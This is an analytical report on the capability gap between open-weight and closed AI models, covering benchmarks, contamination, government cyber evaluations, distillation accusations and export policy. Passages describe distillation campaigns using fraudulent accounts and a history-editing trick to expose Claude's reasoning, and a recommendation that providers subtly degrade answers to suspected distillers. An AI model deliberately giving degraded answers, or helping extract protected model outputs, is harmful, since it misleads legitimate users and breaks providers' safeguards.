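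The length of tasks that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months of progress multiplies it by 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. When the best closed model could handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model could handle tasks of about 7 hours. An office whose jobs take a person an hour or two might notice little difference. If the jobs take a full day or more, the office might find only the closed model worth using, and even that model would fail at about half of 12-hour tasks.

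Epoch's index gives roughly the same ratio. Epoch AI said that when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of METR's task length. At that rate, the 5-point gap in September 2026 would mean that closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as open-weight models could, and the 8-point average gap from earlier in the year would mean tasks about three times as long.

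In Mozilla's calculation, which it calls a simplified reproduction, the task length for open-weight models was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but Dborin's line is a good reason not to count on that.

### Why these estimates may be too low

These comparisons cover only models that someone outside the developer could test. Epoch AI points out that closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or business reasons, and they may have reached a given score privately long before the public date. The companies may therefore be further ahead than the comparisons show, but this matters much less to an agency, which can't buy an unreleased model.

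Some scores in Epoch's index come from developers' own reports, and a developer may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad. Artificial Analysis runs its tests itself, so Raschka's and Dborin's figures largely avoid the problem.

The more serious weakness is that most of the tasks are public, with exceptions such as a set of 657 unpublished office tasks that Artificial Analysis uses. A developer can train a model on problems very similar to those in a public benchmark and raise its score without improving it as much at other work. This affects the measured lag only if one side does it more, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do.

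Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the four benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues used, which would mean it had no lag behind that model, whereas Raschka had it 95 days behind at release. Yet Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to the better products around Claude and largely to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones that developers can imitate in training. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to compare less well with closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones, so the real lag is probably longer than four months.

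## What tests with unpublished tasks show: a longer lag

Most benchmark tasks are on the public web, often with their answers, and developers train language models on text from the web. A model may therefore have been trained on the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can repeat an answer it could not have worked out, so it may fail a question that differs only slightly. Contamination can happen by accident, because people copy popular benchmarks into forum posts, papers and code repositories, and a developer who wants to keep them out of the training data has to find every copy.

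A developer can also train towards a test without using any of its tasks, by training the model on many similar ones. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes how much recent training uses "environments", practice tasks that a program can check automatically, and how a developer can build an environment to mirror one of the tests in a popular index. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. But Lambert calls it "incredibly naive and incorrect" to explain their results by overfitting alone.

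A held-out test rules out contamination as long as its tasks stay secret. It protects less well against training towards the test, since a developer who knows roughly what the tasks are like can train on similar ones. The benefits agency's sorted letters would make a good held-out test if the agency kept them out of its own training data, because they are confidential and no developer should have trained on them.

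Unpublished tasks are harder to keep secret when testing closed models, because the evaluator normally has to send the tasks to the developer's servers. An open-weight model can run on the evaluator's own machines. Leaks from testing therefore tend to help closed models.

### Public and private benchmarks compared

In spring 2026 the team behind WeirdML, a private test of machine-learning programming, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. It had been smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. Open-weight and closed models were also almost level on Arena's style-adjusted scores in early 2025, and the gap was wider a year later.

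The team set threshold scores on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. The gap at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the gap at each of those is 4.3 months. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counts the pair once. The 17 benchmarks gave about 110 gaps.

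The 4.3-month gap could be dated to September 2024 or January 2025, depending on the question. One question is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can answer until they do. The other is how far back one has to go to find closed models at the level of today's best open-weight model. The team asked the second question, so it dated each gap to the open-weight model's release. Otherwise, the most recent figures would include only the gaps that had closed quickly and leave out those that had not yet closed.

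The method gives longer lags than a comparison at release does. Suppose closed models first pass 20 percent on a test in January and 40 percent in July, and the first open-weight model to pass either mark scores 41 percent in December. A comparison at release would put that model about five months behind. The method records a gap for each mark, eleven months and five months, which average eight months. The team counted both gaps on purpose, because open-weight models had gone eleven months without reaching 20 percent. The method treats public and private benchmarks alike, so it doesn't explain why the private ones show a longer lag.

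Other weaknesses affect the private benchmarks more, and nearly all of them would make the lag look too long:

- To protect their tasks, evaluators often run Chinese open-weight models through other companies' servers, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores.
- OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, and tasks from the ARC-AGI tests have passed through the servers of closed developers.
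- The first model over a threshold has often had a lucky run, and evaluators usually test more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky. (This one applies to public benchmarks too.)

Many of the public scores from 2023 and 2024 also came from the developers. The team had to decide which thresholds to discard because nobody had tested an important model. Claude Opus 4.7 made those decisions first, and the researchers overruled some.

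The team speculates that the gap on real work is even larger, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores. However, the known biases inflate the measured gap, so 8 to 10 months may be somewhat too high for private tests. The biases would have to be large to reduce the gap to the 4 to 6 months measured on public tests.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

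The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in five domains. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

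| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Held out | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
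| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Three school mathematics tests | Public | 96 to 100% | 92 to 95% | 90 to 93% | 96 to 97% |
| Combined score | | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI built PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation supplies the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which it calls "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen them.

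CAISI calculated the combined score by item response theory, as Epoch AI does for its index. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds were 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. (CAISI's later reports equate 400 points with a tenfold difference, which would make it 14 times.) GPT-5.5 would therefore have a 93 percent chance on a task where DeepSeek's model had a 50 percent chance, and a 58 percent chance on a harder task where DeepSeek's model had a 10 percent chance.

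The gap looks smaller on single benchmarks. On PortBench, scores of 78 percent and 44 percent give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. This is expected, because the twelvefold ratio applies to one task at a time, while any benchmark contains some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does, which dilute the difference.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so readers may suspect that it picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It could still have preferred certain kinds of test, but DeepSeek also chose the benchmarks in its own report, and it had at least as much reason to pick ones that favored its model.

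Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they have to take that result on trust, but two other tests showed similar gaps. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 percentage points on PortBench, by 33 on ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks came from an independent foundation, and by 39 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The last figure is slightly less certain because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the full score from them.

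Bad configuration is another possible explanation. A gross error is unlikely, because CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. Small choices can still matter. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI's way of averaging gave both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 about 6 points less than the foundation's official scores, so it did not inflate the American models' results.

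The weighting is harder to defend. CAISI weights its five domains equally and divides each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only benchmark in their domain, so each counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench is one of two in its domain, so it counts for a tenth. These three benchmarks, the only ones on which DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind, therefore carry half the weight in a suite of nine.

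The longer lag depends heavily on the unpublished tasks. An earlier evaluation, CAISI (2025), recorded GPT-5's results on four of the public benchmarks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro later beat all four results.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, 2025 evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0% | 74% |
| GPQA | 86.9% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 96% |

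CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two evaluations, so the comparison is rough. But if the two models are equal overall, DeepSeek's model is presumably worse than GPT-5 on some of the other tests. The eight-month lag is an average, and the model was less than eight months behind on published mathematics tests and probably further behind on some other tasks.

In its next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which makes the lag about six months instead of eight. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, less than two months after DeepSeek V4 Pro, and scored within about 2 points of it on all the shared benchmarks except CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it was 7 points ahead. GLM-5.2 may be a slightly better model, but the test suite also no longer included ARC-AGI-2, which probably explains part of the change in the lag.

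CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones, which is not quite the same as comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Alibaba keeps the weights of some Qwen models private, and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss. This made little difference in the first half of 2026, because the best Chinese models that CAISI tested were open-weight and the best American ones were closed. When the WeirdML team repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the results were about the same from July 2024 onward. If a Chinese company stopped publishing its best weights, CAISI's figure would no longer describe the lag of open-weight models.

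### Contamination or harder tasks

The difference between public and held-out tests may not be a good measure of how much open-weight developers train towards benchmarks, because a smaller closed model shows a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was only 8 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but 37 points behind on the held-out PortBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 and 34 points behind. If training towards the test explained the wider gaps on PortBench, OpenAI would have done about as much of it with GPT-5.4 mini as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that PortBench is better at separating strong models from middling ones.

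Open-weight models can also lag far behind on tests that anyone can download. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was half a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, it scored 40.0 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5. These exercises take many steps, and an early mistake can make the later ones fail.

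Private benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the effects of secrecy and difficulty are hard to separate in most of this evidence. When the WeirdML team sorted its benchmarks by subject, reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the team couldn't separate the two causes either. The longer lag on private benchmarks is therefore good evidence that open-weight models are further behind on difficult, unfamiliar tasks than public scores suggest, but much weaker evidence about why.

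### What the cybersecurity tests found

Governments have tested the gap more thoroughly in cybersecurity than in any other field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of 96 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and simulated computer networks that it calls cyber ranges. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

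To compare with older results, the institute used 70 of the 96 tasks. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 called for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute also ran all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed model.

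The cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a long plan. The one with published results, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at the time.

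So the lag was longer on the long task than on the short ones, as one would expect from CAISI's results. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked a particular skill or lost track of its plan. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Using different tests, CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, so the lower figure of about four months is fairly solid for GLM-5.2.

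The open-weight models were much cheaper to run.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 100-million-token run on the cyber range | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| 100-million-token run on the cyber range | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Each short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| Each short task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

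These are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, but the institute ran the open-weight models through other providers. The very low figure for DeepSeek probably comes from its discount on repeated text. A model working through a long task rereads most of its earlier text at every step, and in May DeepSeek charged 1.45 cents per million tokens for text it had already processed.

The saving also depends on the closed model chosen for comparison. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which had a similar combined score, and found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. For an agency that doesn't need the best closed model, the relevant price comparison is with a small closed one, and the difference may be modest.

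### Kimi K3 and later models

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before the company published the model's weights. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven.

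The other main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets the flawed version and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2 had scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, where the attacker can run any code, while the top American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

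UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these score gaps into months, and the results are preliminary. Because of how Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and the model's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, so customers using the public versions would have seen a smaller gap.

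The score gap can be large even when the lag is fairly short, if closed models have just improved sharply. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest gains in cyber capability that the British institute had ever seen. An open-weight model only a few months behind would still have lacked those gains.

Epoch AI's figures for October fit this account. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index made up of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model by then was GLM-5.3, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 160 points. That is above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and just below two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, and with models this close together, an error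 of 2 or 3 points could shift the lag by a month or more.

By December an open-weight model had caught up with the spring's jump in closed-model performance. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three new ranges with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, which implies a lag of four to five months. Neither model completed the hardest range. The institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

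### Why the estimates differ

The table brings together the main estimates of the lag, starting with those that rest mostly on public tests.

| Method | Date | Estimate by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, average since January 2023 | October 2025 | Epoch AI | About 3 |
| Epoch's index, average for January to May 2026 | May 2026 | Epoch AI (2026) | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Nine public benchmarks, thresholds | Spring 2026 | WeirdML team | 4 to 6 |
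| Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 at release | June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 3.4 |
| Average of 18 measures from Artificial Analysis | June 2026 | Dborin | Just under 5 |
| Four benchmarks, time to pass Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | 4.8 |
| Length of tasks | 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 |
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | December 2026 | Raschka | 3 |
| Eight private benchmarks, thresholds | Spring 2026 | WeirdML team | 8 to 10 |
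| Nine benchmarks, two held out, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
| Nine benchmarks, one held out, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI | 6 |
| Photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | Epoch AI | 7 |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI | 4 |
| Cybersecurity tasks and ranges | July 2026 | UK AISI | 4 to 7 |
| Cybersecurity version of Epoch's index | October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 |
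| New cyber ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | UK AISI | 4 to 5 |

Some of the spread comes from how each estimate defines the lag. The stricter rule for catching up added two months to Epoch AI's figure, lags measured on release day are shorter than averages, and the threshold method also counts the older gaps that a new model closes. These definitions alone may explain differences of a month or two between rows.

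GLM-5.2 allows a cleaner comparison because several groups measured it against earlier closed models. Measured from its release date, the model's lag was 3.4 months on the Intelligence Index, about four months on both governments' short cybersecurity tests, six months on CAISI's general suite and almost seven months on the British institute's long simulated attack. The model and the date are the same in every case, so the choice of tests must account for most of this twofold range.

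For this reason, Lambert objects to treating the gap as a single number. An agency can reasonably plan on a lag of three to five months for short, familiar tasks, but six to ten months is the safer assumption for long or unusual work.

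## Why open-weight models catch up and why the gap reopens

A lag of a few months is short given how unequal the developers' computing power is. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, and leading Chinese AI founders say their country is about two years behind the United States in computing power, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026). These companies must be making up most of that disadvantage in other ways.

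### Copying what works, at a falling price

The simplest explanation for why open-weight models catch up is that ideas spread. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory pulls ahead with a new technique, and its competitors then work out what it did and reproduce it. By the time OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering, every major laboratory was already publishing research on giving models more computing time per answer. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Competitors also see from the leading laboratory's product that an approach works, so they waste less on approaches that don't.

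Reaching a given level of performance also gets cheaper. Meta's Llama 3.1, the best open-weight model of summer 2024, had 405 billion weights. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o with about a sixth as many. Training material gets cheaper too. Lambert reports that the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new practice environments, which their followers, many of them Chinese, later buy at a steep discount.

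### How distillation works

A developer can also learn directly from a competitor's model through distillation, in which a stronger "teacher" model produces the training material for a "student" model. In the fullest version, the developer sees the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token and trains the student to match those probabilities. Closed developers don't normally give that much access, so outsiders instead collect the teacher's written answers and train the student on them as on any other text, or have the teacher grade the student's own answers.

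Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

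The amount of distilled data is small compared with a model's main training data. US security agencies describe "billions of tokens" taken from American models, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of that. Distilled answers therefore can't supply most of what a model knows about language and the world. They matter more in the last stages of training, when a few thousand good examples can teach a model how to break down a problem or use a tool.

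### Why distillation rarely puts a follower ahead

A student model that only imitates its teacher has no better answers to learn from than the teacher's. Imitation also takes time. If a developer needs four months to collect answers, train on them and release the result, even a perfect copy comes out four months after the original, and the teacher's developer may have a better model by then. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

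A student model can still outperform its teacher on some tasks. The student's developer can combine answers from several teachers, discard wrong answers, or train the student on problems whose solutions a program can check. In the last case, though, the improvement comes from the student's own attempts and the computing power used to produce and learn from them.

A student model also can't learn a skill from answers its teacher doesn't give. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is why Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This is plausible, but Kimi K3 was also weak in mathematics, which no safety filter blocks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models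 Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, then roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on the British institute's simulated networks in December. Unless Moonshot AI had found a way around the filters, it must have had another source of hacking skill.

### The American accusations and the Chinese reply

In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

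The US government took up the complaint on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. He accused organisations based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Kratsios conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. But the models let foreign companies sell products that look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Kratsios promised American companies information and help with their defences, but the memorandum imposed no penalties.

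In September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

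Some details in the agencies' account seem inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek updated both models later, which may partly explain the discrepancy. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released with open weights.

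The agencies also say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and had to switch it off for part of that time. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and must have been largely trained by the time Fable 5 came out, so Fable 5's answers could have improved only the final stages of training.

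The agencies object that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million omits the true cost of distilled data. This objection also depends on how one counts. At $15 per million tokens, for example, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. The omission is large only if "true cost" includes what American companies spent building the teacher model.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote its spokesperson describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials had also defended distillation as standard practice at private talks in Chengdu in July, and had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

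### How much distillation explains

The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in which explanation is believed.

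The public evidence shows that distillation happened on a large scale, but it shows very little about how much it helped. The agencies infer its importance from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show that the companies found distillation worth the effort, but they might have done nearly as well without it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook the practice environments that now dominate training.

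scaling01 looked for a sign of distillation in the speed of progress. On Artificial Analysis' main index, Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, despite having less computing power. But the index covers skills that developers can easily practise for, and catching up is easier than leading, so the pattern would probably appear without distillation too.

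A better test of distillation's importance may be under way. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October 2026. One stops users from editing the conversation history, a way of getting Claude to expose its reasoning. If distillation is as central as the agencies claim, and the defences work, the lag should grow noticeably over the following months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in early November, too soon to show whether the defences have had that effect.

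### Investment by a few companies

A lab that uses distillation still has to pay for the main training run. Kimi K3 has nearly twice as many weights as DeepSeek V4, and someone had to buy or rent the chips to train them all. Kratsios has also accused Moonshot AI of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from export to China. If so, Kimi K3 owed its performance partly to the same hardware American laboratories use.

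China's government has its own reasons to support open releases. Cheung and Wang argue that these releases help compensate for China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Still, the leading open-weight models come from a handful of companies, and if two or three of them changed strategy, the lag behind closed models could grow by months.

American companies have also returned to open releases. OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2, in August 2025, and Reflection AI, which calls itself America's open frontier laboratory, raised $2 billion two months later, according to State of AI. Amazon released Ergo in December 2026. None of these releases has taken the open-weight lead from the Chinese companies.

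### What widens the gap

Computing power is probably the most important advantage that followers can't copy. The amount needed to train a model rises with the number of weights and the amount of text. More computing power also lets a laboratory try more ideas and serve a larger model to customers. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion weights, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. A competitor that knew exactly how Anthropic trained such a model could still be unable to afford to train one.

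Private data is a growing advantage for closed developers. Any developer can train on the large amount of computer code on the public web, but much less of the working material of accountants, lawyers and doctors is public. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle as closed developers move into these fields. Closed developers also see how customers use products such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and can improve the model and the product together.

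The best closed models improved abruptly in spring 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. R Street's *Model Panic* reports that it had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in other widely used software. scaling01 estimated its score on Epoch AI's index at 161, compared with a preliminary 155.5 for Kimi K3 in July. scaling01 also extended the trend of Chinese models and predicted that they would reach 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview.

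Open-weight models had probably caught up with Mythos Preview by November. That month, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, and scaling01 estimates that the older Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. That would make the catch-up time about seven months, though the two indices may not agree.

### How unreleased models hide part of the gap

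Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not to the exact version the company announced in April. Fable 5, a similar model for the general public, came out 105 days later, on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo lagged that public release by 175 days, or about six months. Counting from 24 February instead would make the lag 280 days, or about nine months.

The error is smaller if the open-weight developer also held its model back, because only the difference between the two delays matters. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the true lag. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it, so estimates for earlier years may be just as distorted.

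A company that delays releasing a model can widen the gap as well as hide it. Competitors can't distil the model or study what it does well until outsiders have access. Meanwhile, the apparent gap shrinks as open-weight developers catch up with the older models on sale, then jumps when the new model comes out. scaling01 argued that this was happening in July 2026, when Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up but Anthropic and OpenAI presumably had finished newer models they had not yet released.

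### Whether developers will go on publishing weights

A company that trails the leaders has good reasons to publish its model weights. Open weights attract users who would otherwise choose a better-known closed model, as well as customers who fear being cut off. The day after the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. Publishing becomes less attractive as a company gets closer to the leaders, because it has more to lose by giving away its best model. Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed. Meta's leading Muse models are also closed, but *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to Muse Glimmer, an open Meta model small enough for a personal device.

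The Chinese government may matter more than any of these companies. In July 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options included a ban on public release, according to CNAS (2026). Days later President Xi Jinping called for more openness in AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against reading too much into that call, since Xi demanded "security and controllability" in the same speech. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which basic models could be released freely, the most advanced would need a security review, and the most sensitive could be used only within China.

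On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. But a new model isn't public until its developer releases it, so a first release might still need a licence. The draft also exempts access through websites and apps, so a Chinese company could sell a closed model abroad more easily than it could publish an advanced open one.

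CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't stopping releases now but is making clear that it can. The second reading fits better so far, because Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the proposal. Releases will probably continue, though the risk of restriction is greater for the most capable models than for slightly less capable ones.

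### What a government can influence

Governments have little control over the spread of published methods or the falling cost of matching older models, but they have more control over chips. US export controls have helped keep American companies ahead, and in November 2026 the US government announced that it would tighten them. Developers can partly get around the controls by distilling American models or using chips they aren't supposed to have.

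Governments can make distillation harder, but probably can't stop it. Just Security recommends clearer antitrust guidance, because American companies share little information about suspected distillers for fear of breaking antitrust law. A bill in the House of Representatives would require a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them. By October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on its main trade blacklist over distillation. The agencies also advise companies to subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers. That could harm a legitimate heavy user, such as a government office processing thousands of documents, if a company mistook it for a distiller.

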